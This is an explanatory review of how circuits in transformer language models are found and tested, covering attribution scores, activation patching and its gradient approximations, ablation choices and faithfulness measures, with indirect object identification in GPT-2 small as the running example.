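# Do circuits found by attribution hold up under ablation and joint refitting?

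## Circuits, attribution and ablation: the background

A circuit is a set of parts that researchers propose as the source of a particular behaviour in a trained neural network. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. A language model has too many parts to study one at a time, so researchers usually start with an attribution method, which scores each part by how much it seems to matter to the behaviour. The top-scoring parts become the candidate circuit. To test whether the candidate actually produces the behaviour, researchers switch off parts of the network, which is called ablation, and measure how much of the behaviour is left. They can also retrain the remaining parts and measure again.

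### The transformer as a running sum

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a number called a logit for every token that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. The computation starts from an embedding, a vector that represents the token at that position. This vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, and each part adds its output to the vector.

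Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer takes its input from the stream, which does no processing itself, and adds its output back.

The sum can be split further, into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP neurons. An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes weights over the positions up to its own (it "attends" to those with high weights) and adds a mix of the information from them to the stream. Programmers usually implement all the heads of a layer as one large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as running the heads independently and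 adding up their outputs. An MLP neuron works within a single position. It computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by that number. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats both heads and neurons as additive updates to one shared vector. The logits are a roughly linear function of the final total, so we can calculate how much a single head or neuron adds directly to a given logit. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this technique, which is usually called direct logit attribution.

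Additivity makes it reasonable to draw the model as a graph. A component is any part that one can switch off separately, such as a head, a neuron or a learned feature (a direction in the activations found by a separate training procedure). An edge carries one component's output into another's input. Since outputs stay in the sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 as directly as that of a head in layer 8, so edges can connect distant layers. A circuit is a set of components or edges, and everything outside it is its complement. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Its search algorithm kept 68 of those edges for one behaviour, completing a range of dates with a later year.

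Most of the difficulties in testing circuits arise because the components' outputs add up, but their effects on the behaviour need not. Each component computes its output from the sum of everything before it, usually nonlinearly, so changing an early output also changes later ones.

### A running example: indirect object identification

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Linguists call Mary the indirect object and John the subject, and the task of predicting the right name goes by indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does it. Their metric, the number that measures the behaviour, is the gap between two logits:

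logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates the average was 3.56, and the model preferred the indirect object 99.3% of the time. (A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".)

A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out something close to this procedure. They searched backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with the one it would have made on a prompt with three unrelated names, and recorded how the logit difference changed. They then looked for the heads that feed the ones they had found, and repeated this step back through the model. The table lists the heads' roles, with S1 and S2 for the first and second "John"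 and END for the last position in the prompt.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about S1 to the next position ("went") |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At S2, attend to S1 and add a signal of where it stands |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by attending from S2 to the position after S1, with the help of the previous token heads |
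| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal from S2 to END, where it lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At END, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At END, attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute little until someone removes the name movers |

The evidence for these roles varies, and it is clearest for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues computed what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers looked odd at first, but *Copy Suppression* (2023) later explained them as heads that suppress a token that earlier components already predict. The duplicate token and induction heads have been tested less, and Wang and colleagues list the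 tests they did not have time to run.

The documented IOI circuit consists of 26 heads that operate with every MLP layer switched on. Removing any one MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the task impossible. The claim that "26 heads perform IOI" is therefore too strong unless it mentions the MLPs.

IOI has nevertheless become the field's standard test case. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included it in *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, because so many people had studied it, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the published head groups as its reference circuit. GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models, and even GPT-2 medium looked messier in a preliminary analysis by Wang and colleagues, where some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names at all.

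### Scores, ablations and the three criteria

An attribution score estimates one component's effect on the metric while the rest of the network is intact. Activation patching measures this effect directly. It runs the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour, replaces one component's output with its output on a contrasting prompt, and records how far the metric moves. This is slow because every component needs a separate run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a popular, faster approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It multiplies the difference between the component's two outputs by the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric responds to a small change at that point, and averages this over several points between the two inputs. This method scores every component at once.

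Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no task information. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation inserts its output on another prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They instead inserted means over prompts with three unrelated names, which removes information about which name is which but preserves the information that some name belongs there. The choice of replacement value partly determines which task the circuit covers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, advise using zeros if the circuit is meant to include the components that determine that a name comes next. Means are suitable if that decision is taken as given.

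The measured damage also depends on the inserted value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces each IOI component. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. The best constant carries no more information about the prompt than a zero does, so the extra damage under zero ablation must come from the inserted value, which disrupts the later components. On these figures, such disruption accounts for most of the damage that the usual ablations measure.

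Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's metric the circuit reproduces when the rest of the model is ablated. Their 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87%. Mueller and colleagues first subtract a fully ablated model's metric, so that 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the full model. Scores can exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the same three criteria to larger models, a set of 189 heads alone does better than the intact model. A circuit is complete if it responds to the removal of any of its parts as the full model does. It is minimal if it needs every component, though a component's contribution may show only after other components are removed.

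Some papers define "complete" differently. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a circuit is complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating every component under consideration. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also treats completeness as a form of necessity, and reports that ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0% for 69 of the 75 circuits it tested in Pythia models. This kind of test ablates the whole circuit at once, and is much easier to pass than one that covers every subset.

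### Four meanings of "load-bearing"

People who call a component load-bearing may have any of four results in mind. The sections below take the corresponding tests in this order:

1. The component scored high in the intact model.
2. It belongs to a set that is enough for the behaviour when everything else is ablated.
3. The behaviour suffers when one removes it.
4. The behaviour still suffers when one removes it and then refits the rest of the network.

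A component can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the name movers do. They have the largest positive direct effects of any heads on the logit difference. They are also sufficient, given the heads that feed them. A reduced circuit in which the three name movers are the only heads left to copy the answer comes within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that scores from the intact model identify these backup heads only slightly better than chance. When heads compensate like this within a single run, it is called self-repair, and it means that ablation can underestimate a component's contribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) starts from this problem.

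*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy case to show that a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If component C produces the behaviour only when A and B both work, breaking either one breaks the behaviour, but repairing only A when both are broken does not restore it. If C needs only one of them, repairing either one restores the behaviour, but breaking just one has no effect. A real network can contain both arrangements.

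Something like the AND arrangement appears at scale in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuits behind the distinction between living and non-living things. Ablating just the 20 top-scoring edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in each of four models, from GPT-2 to models with around four billion parameters. The sets of edges that could do the task alone were often large. The top 20 edges were therefore clearly needed, but this doesn't imply that they were sufficient or that the lower-ranked edges did nothing.

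The first three tests leave the model's parameters unchanged. Li and Janson make this a condition of measuring importance. They allow the ablated model to differ from the original only in the value of the ablated component, because the aim is to interpret this particular model. A joint refit does not meet this condition, since it removes some components, re-optimises the parameters of all the retained ones together, and then measures the behaviour again.

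Refitting can therefore make a component unnecessary even if it was needed under zero ablation. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt. Zero ablation removes that vector and may seriously damage performance, but refitting can restore it by adjusting a bias, a constant term that some retained component already has. With enough training, however, the retained components may learn the task afresh. The experiment then shows what the remaining network can learn, which may have little to do with how the original network did the task.

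*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small-scale example in which refitting a probe, rather than the model, changes the conclusion drawn from an ablation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some quantity from a network's activations. To test whether the network uses that quantity, researchers commonly delete the direction the probe relies on and see whether the network's accuracy drops. When Jiang refitted the probe after the deletion, it regained its original accuracy in every case tested, so the ablation had not removed its target. After a more thorough deletion, which repeatedly fits new probes and projects out what they find, representations that had looked inert turned out to support most of the network's performance on the task. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so this is evidence about whether an ablation removes its target, and it leaves open which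 components a refitted model would still need.

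## Ranking components: what an attribution score measures and misses

Whether a high attribution score shows that a component is important to a behaviour depends on what the score estimates. Common attribution methods estimate different things, and some can give a score of zero to a component that produces the whole behaviour.

### From activation patching to gradients

To write activation patching as a formula, call the prompt that produces the behaviour the clean prompt, x, and the contrasting one the corrupted prompt, x′. For IOI, x′ might have a third name in place of the second "John". With M for the metric and c(x) for the output of component c on prompt x, the effect of c is:

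effect(c) = M(x) − M(x, with c(x) replaced by c(x′))

Everything after c recomputes, so this is the exact single effect of c for that pair of prompts. But the separate runs add up. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. (They treat each neuron at each position as a separate component.)

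Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate based on the gradient:

AtP(c) = (c(x) − c(x′)) · ∂M/∂c, with the gradient computed at the clean prompt

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score them all on a pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the scores across prompts. Otherwise, a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half would seem to do nothing.

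Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections. The input of a component v is the sum of all earlier outputs, so corrupting the edge from u to v means changing u's term in that sum for v alone:

EAP(u → v) = (u(x) − u(x′)) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

These estimates are accurate only if the metric responds roughly linearly to the component. Suppose the metric is M = min(1, a), which rises with the component's output a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. Let a be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a from 3 to 0 takes the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the slope at a = 3 is 0, so attribution patching gives 3 × 0 = 0. Using the slope at the corrupted end, which is 1, gives 3 × 1 = 3, which is also wrong.

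Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the slope along the whole line from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. This always works when only one quantity varies, because adding up the slopes along the line gives the total change. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a few points. With five points (a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), only the first has a slope of 1, so the score is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. That is too low, but the component would stay in the ranking.

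Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP to get EAP-IG:

EAP-IG(u → v) = (u(x) − u(x′)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂(input of v), with the k-th gradient computed at the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

The EAP-IG experiments use m = 5 steps. The intermediate inputs blend the two prompts' token embeddings, so all components move together from their corrupted to their clean outputs. Activation patching moves one component and leaves the rest of the model's input clean. EAP-IG would therefore differ from activation patching even with infinitely many steps.

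On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching scores, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking matched the exact patching ranking better only among roughly the top 50 edges.

Getting those few edges right made a large difference on some tasks. In subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. This task needs the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and the other methods gave that edge a high score. On IOI, however, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching scores passed 0.8.

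Exact scores did not always give the best circuit. On a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"), a version of EAP-IG reached full faithfulness within 2,000 edges, and neither circuit from exact scores did. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit might have done better because it left out components that work against the answer. They select edges by absolute score because selecting by signed score would discard such components, including IOI's negative name movers, even though the resulting circuit would perform better.

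Direct logit attribution needs neither a corrupted prompt nor a gradient. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write it as follows:

DLA(c) = c(x) · d, where d = γ ⊙ (Uₜ − Ū) / σ

Here c(x) is the component's output at the last position, and Uₜ is the vector the model multiplies with the final residual stream to get the logit of token t. Ū is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting it removes any change that raises all logits equally, which would not affect the probabilities. Just before computing the logits, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by its spread σ and multiplying each coordinate by a fixed gain γ (⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication). For IOI, one can replace Uₜ − Ū with the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John".

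This score measures what a component adds to the answer, which may be quite different from what the model would lose without it. Chen and colleagues extend the calculation by passing each component's credit back to the components that fed it. On IOI prompts, components in layer 0 received a lot of credit, but they behave like a constant, receiving about as much on control prompts without the repeated name. By contrast, components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the traced routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Patching subtracts such constants automatically, because a component with the same output on both prompts has no effect when patched.

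### Why a component that matters can score low

Four different things can produce a misleadingly low score, and an exact ablation of the single component corrects only some of them.

| Cause | Methods with misleadingly low scores | Does exact single ablation correct the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Gradient at the clean prompt | Yes |
| Effects through later components | Direct logit attribution | Yes |
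| Cancellation | Gradient estimates that misjudge one of two opposing effects | It corrects the estimate, but the true net effect may be small too |
| Redundancy | Gradients and exact single ablation | No |

**Saturation**, the min(1, a) case, is common in transformer attention. A head computes an attention score for each position from two vectors, a query and a key, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, a small change in its score barely changes the weight, but swapping in the query from another prompt might change it a lot. Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys in Pythia-12B whose effects attribution underestimated for this reason. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only for what comes after. Doing this for all queries and keys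 takes less compute than two forward passes.

**Effects through later components** are a problem for direct logit attribution in particular. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where the name movers attend, so their direct contribution to the logits is a poor measure of their role. Activation patching includes such effects because it recomputes the later components, and the gradient methods include them approximately. Capturing these effects requires a different kind of score rather than a more accurate gradient.

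Attribution is harder when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later component, so its true total effect is 0.5. If a gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −4.95, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop. It repeats attribution patching once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and combines the absolute results:

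GradDrop(c) = 1/(L − 1) × Σ over layers ℓ of |AtP(c) without the gradient through layer ℓ|

In the example, dropping the layer that carries the −4.95 leaves a score of 5, so the component no longer disappears from the ranking. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer removes its direct effect. Kramár and colleagues use the name AtP\* for attribution patching with both GradDrop and the attention fix.

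Kramár and colleagues tested the cancellation explanation on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain by examining the three most underrated neurons among those that GradDrop rescued. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation predicts, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains why it was underrated, the opposing effects must both have been indirect. GradDrop helped less when the team averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differed from one prompt to the next.

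GradDrop's score no longer estimates the single effect, which is still 0.5 in the example. Kramár and colleagues use their scores as a filter and then patch the top components exactly. This removes overrated components but misses underrated ones, because they are never patched. To check for these, they ablate random subsets of the unselected components and compare the average damage with and without each component in the subset. From this they calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest single effect that the ranking could have missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it gives no such bound for components that matter only jointly.

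Attribution scores can miss redundant components even if every single-component effect is exact. Suppose the metric is M = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1 on the clean prompt and a = b = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either a or b alone lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and leaves M at 1, while patching both lowers M to 0. The single effects are therefore both 0, while the joint effect and the interaction are both 1. Because the two zeros are correct, a more accurate approximation of the single effects would return them too.

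An attribution method can register both components only if it changes both together. EAP-IG does this to some extent because it blends the whole input. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 afterwards, so each gets a score of 1/2. This might be one reason EAP-IG sometimes finds a better circuit than exact single-edge patching.

### Changing the gradient to estimate joint effects

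Redundancy can arise inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions, where the attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Ablating the first position's attention score makes softmax move its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Only ablating both scores changes the output.

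The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j, and gⱼ the rate at which the output logit z responds to that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σ over k ≠ j of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If all the positions with sizeable weights contribute equally, gⱼ − gₖ is 0 for each of them, and what is left comes from positions with almost no weight. Any component that influences the head through its queries or keys therefore also gets a low score. Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they tested across seven language models, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

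GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) makes three changes to the backward pass. The most novel one recomputes the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature, which flattens them, and uses the flattened weights for the gradient. If the weights were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 would raise the last one to about 0.07. That position, whose value differs from the other two, then counts for more in the sum, and the gradient no longer disappears.

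GIM's second change is to treat the normalisation divisor as a constant. Normalisation divides the stream by its own spread before each layer uses it. Removing a large output shrinks the stream, so the remaining outputs get scaled up, which hides part of the damage.

The third corrects scores that are too high. Suppose a query is 4X and a key is 5X, with X = 3. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting X to 0 lowers it by 180. But the gradient with respect to X is 120, so the linear estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, because it counts X once through the query and again through the key. GIM divides by 2 wherever the model multiplies two such quantities.

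On the circuit-finding tasks in MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, GIM had an average score of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, 0.93 for EAP and 0.27 for a random ranking. This score summarises how well circuits of different sizes perform, and it keeps rising as they outperform the full model. GIM and EAP-IG did about equally well on a second measure, the distance between the circuit's performance and the model's. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may simply be better at telling helpful components from harmful ones. If so, it is better at finding circuits that get the answer right, but not necessarily circuits that behave like the model.

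They also acknowledge the limits of their assumptions. The softmax change treats every perturbation as if it affected all the interacting attention scores, which will sometimes be false. Dividing by 2 is right only if a component affects both factors equally, and many components don't. The joint effect is also the wrong quantity for estimating what happens when only one component is removed.

### Redundant components that rank too high

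Redundancy can also inflate gradient scores. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to reverse or sort lists of integers, using lists of 3 to 7 numbers for training and 8 to 11 for testing. Ye ranked the 20 components (16 heads and 4 MLPs) by the size of the loss gradient with respect to each component's weights and, separately, by the accuracy lost when its output was replaced by its mean output.

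The two rankings agreed fairly well on reversal, with a Spearman correlation that averaged 0.72 over nine training runs. This measure is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On sorting it averaged only 0.27 over ten runs, ranging from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages. Compared with ablation, the gradient mostly overrated heads in the second layer and underrated heads in the last.

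On sorting, removing the overrated components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as a 14-fold effect, but this compares a joint effect with an average single effect. Removing several components would give a ratio above 1 even if their effects just added up, so 14 overstates the interaction. The results also varied a lot between runs. In one run the drop went from 9 points singly to 14 jointly, and in another from −0.5 to 73.

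The single ablations may be misleading, rather than the gradient scores. Ye calls the overrated components "Gradient Bloats", on the grounds that they matter little, but if sorting collapses without them, their high gradient scores seem reasonable. When Ye removed the top two components of each kind, sorting accuracy fell by 25.4 points without the Gradient Bloats and by 13.9 without the underrated "Hidden Heroes". The Hidden Heroes mattered more only on reversal, where accuracy fell by 36.4 points without them and by 10.1 without the Gradient Bloats.

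The experiment is also only indirect evidence about attribution patching, because Ye's score measures how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights and doesn't use a corrupted prompt. Ye's preliminary comparison with activation patching found a correlation of −0.445 between the two rankings, but it covers only one training run.

### Interactions inside an exact patching score

Even an exact score depends on where one starts. Activation patching as defined above begins with a clean run and corrupts one component, which researchers call noising. One can also begin with a corrupted run and restore one component to its clean output, which is denoising:

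noising(c) = M(clean) − M(clean, with c corrupted)

denoising(c) = M(corrupted, with c clean) − M(corrupted)

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two the interaction term:

INT(c) = noising(c) − denoising(c)

The interaction term (INT) measures how much the effect of c depends on whether the rest of the model is working from the clean or the corrupted prompt. In the min(1, a + b) example, noising a has an effect of 0 because b is still there, while denoising a takes the metric from 0 to 1, so the interaction term is −1. (If c and everything that bypasses it are treated as two components, INT is their interaction with the sign reversed.) A negative term means the rest of the model makes c less necessary, and a positive one means c has a larger effect when the rest of the model has the clean prompt. Heimersheim and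 Nanda's OR case is a simple example of a negative term, and their AND case is a simple example of a positive one.

The size of the term depends on three quantities:

|INT| ≤ (size of the change in c) × (size of the change in what bypasses c) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

There is no interaction if the later computation is linear, and little if the prompts are nearly identical. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern when they compared noising and denoising rankings of attention heads, using exact patching for both.

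| Task and model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | Singular or plural subject | 0.996 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | One word changed | 0.603 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 XL | A different start year | 0.10 |

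In the last two rows, noising and denoising would produce almost unrelated rankings of the same heads, even though neither ranking would contain an approximation error.

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shows what the denoising and noising rankings each leave out. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, +2.575. Its interaction term is −2.281, so its noising effect is only +0.294, which ranks twelfth. Four of the backup name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising effect but between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

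Denoising has the opposite weakness and can miss heads whose effect depends on later heads. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high. Restoring one of these heads alone in a run with three unrelated names achieves very little, because the later heads that use its signal about the repeated name have no clean information to work with.

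Running both directions and keeping any head that scores high in either is a sensible precaution. It doubles the compute, though, and still won't find every head, since a dormant backup can score low in both. Doing well on a benchmark with a known answer is also weak evidence if the benchmark's models were compiled from programs instead of trained. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models and found practically no interaction in 99 of them.

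Adding up scores to predict the effect of removing a set of components makes the same problem worse. The joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on within the set. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their outputs on a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so no single score per head could represent both effects.

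### How many components carry a prediction?

A ranking still needs a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change the size of the circuit by a factor of several hundred. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, a single-author preprint from September, illustrates this with a model trained on the GPT-2 small architecture. Oskin treats each MLP neuron and each of the 64 channels in every attention head as a separate component, which gives 46,080 components. Oskin scores them by direct logit attribution, so contributions can be positive or negative, and their sum N is the net contribution to the predicted token's logit.

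Oskin ranks the components and counts how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. There are three possible totals, and each gives a very different median count over 115 predictions:

| Total | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Net contribution N | 53 |
| Sum of the positive contributions | 11,974 |
| Sum of all absolute values | 23,971 |

The counts differ so much because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. In this model, the negative contributions total about 20 times the net, so for a net of 1 logit, the positive contributions total about 21 and the negative ones about −20. Reaching 90% then takes 0.9 logits under the signed count, 18.9 under the positive count and nearly 37 under the absolute count.

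Oskin then ran two ablation tests on the same model. In the first, Oskin removed the top contributors in order until the predicted token changed. This took a median of 13 components, though for some predictions no number of removals in this order was enough. The removed components are necessary as a group, but the test doesn't show that the prediction depends on each of them. In the second, Oskin looked for a small set of components that could produce the token with every other neuron and attention channel at that position set to zero. The median size of this set was 8.

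These three counts come from different procedures, and the attribution ranking alone does not identify the sufficient set. Keeping the eight highest contributors reproduced the token in only 7% of cases. To find a sufficient set, Oskin had to start from a set of top contributors, add components that supplied them with input, and then remove any that weren't needed. This search uses the known answer at every step, and the other positions in the text compute normally throughout. The search also has more than one solution, since when Oskin started it from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no member with the original ones.

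As Oskin acknowledges, direct credit also overstates the importance of late layers, because their outputs point more directly at the logits. The later half of the layers received about twice as much credit as the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 contributors from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. A component that acts only by changing what later ones compute gets no credit. The scores also don't predict the effect of removal very well. When Oskin removed top contributors, the logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their scores.

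Oskin argues for dividing by the net total on the grounds that most of the cancelling contributions maintain the residual stream and have little to do with the particular token. Oskin's evidence is that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for about 74% of what a layer adds. Ranking by signed contribution also picks out components that affect the predicted token more selectively. Removing the top 16 lowered that token's logit by 5.1 times the average change in other logits, compared with 2.9 times when Oskin ranked by absolute value. This is a good argument for keeping the sign when ranking, but it doesn't settle which total to divide by, since one can rank by signed contribution and still require 90% of the positive total.

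The objection to using the net is that it obscures how much the other components contribute. If the positive contributions add up to 21 logits, the 53 components supply only 0.9 of them, or about 4%. The others look negligible only when they are all added together, because their 20.1 positive logits nearly cancel their 20 negative ones. The arithmetic gives no reason to group them this way. A different group of positive contributors could also supply 0.9 logits, though it would need more members.

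Oskin notes that the count barely changes when the threshold rises from 90% to 99%, but this would be so even if the tail had a large effect, so it doesn't support Oskin's inference that the tail hardly matters. When the largest positive contributions are added first, the running total passes 99% of the net while it is still climbing towards 21, and comes back down only when the negative contributions are added.

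Dividing by the net is also unreliable when the net is small, because a single component can then exceed 100% of it. Chen and colleagues set a minimum for the denominators in their method to stop credit from growing without limit when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Oskin avoids the most severe cases by using only predictions with a model probability of at least 0.3, and finds that the count falls as the model's confidence rises. The figure of 53 therefore applies to fairly confident predictions, and to attention channels counted individually. The same calculation gives 24 when whole heads are counted instead.

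## Running the circuit alone: ablating everything else

A ranking and a cutoff give a candidate circuit. The natural test is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour is left. If enough is left, the circuit is sufficient, but only under that ablation, because the same circuit can pass with one replacement value and fail with another.

### The test step by step

1. Choose the prompts, the metric and the value that will replace each ablated output.
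2. Score the components and rank them.
3. Keep the top k and ablate the rest.
4. Measure the metric, preferably on prompts that played no part in the scoring, and convert it to a faithfulness score.
5. Repeat for other values of k, from an empty circuit up to the whole model.

Let M(Cₖ) be the metric when only the top k components are intact, M(full) the metric of the intact model, and M(∅) the metric when every component is ablated. Then:

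faithfulness(k) = (M(Cₖ) − M(∅)) / (M(full) − M(∅))

The curve starts at 0 for the empty circuit and ends at 1 for the whole model, but it can fall as well as rise in between because some components make the answer less likely.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 1 in the fully ablated model and 3 in the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%. Wang and colleagues didn't subtract M(∅) when they tested the IOI circuit, and their method would give 3/4, or 75%, here.

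The difference can be much larger if the ablated model still does well. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. Addition was among the model's top three predictions 99% of the time even after they had resample-ablated every component of the encoder (the part that reads the data points). They attribute this to how common addition is in the training data. When they used mean ablation instead, their search for small addition and multiplication circuits returned circuits with no components, which can look faithful if there is no baseline to compare them with.

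Whether a circuit passes also depends on the metric. One circuit for the logarithm, with 47 components, passed their test because its average normalised logit score was 0.23, within 0.1 of the full model's 0.31. Yet it ranked the logarithm first in 0% of cases and nearly always ranked it second, while the full model ranked it first in 31%. The circuit therefore reproduces the behaviour if that means giving the logarithm a reasonable score, but not if it means predicting the logarithm.

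### How the settings change the task

Miller and colleagues showed how much the remaining settings matter. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies, found that no two were the same, and then retested published circuits while varying the settings.

The IOI circuit specifies which heads feed which, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection between the retained heads in place, including those outside the circuit. Edge ablation cuts those connections too, so it tests the proposed circuit more closely. Treating every path from input to output separately would be finer still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

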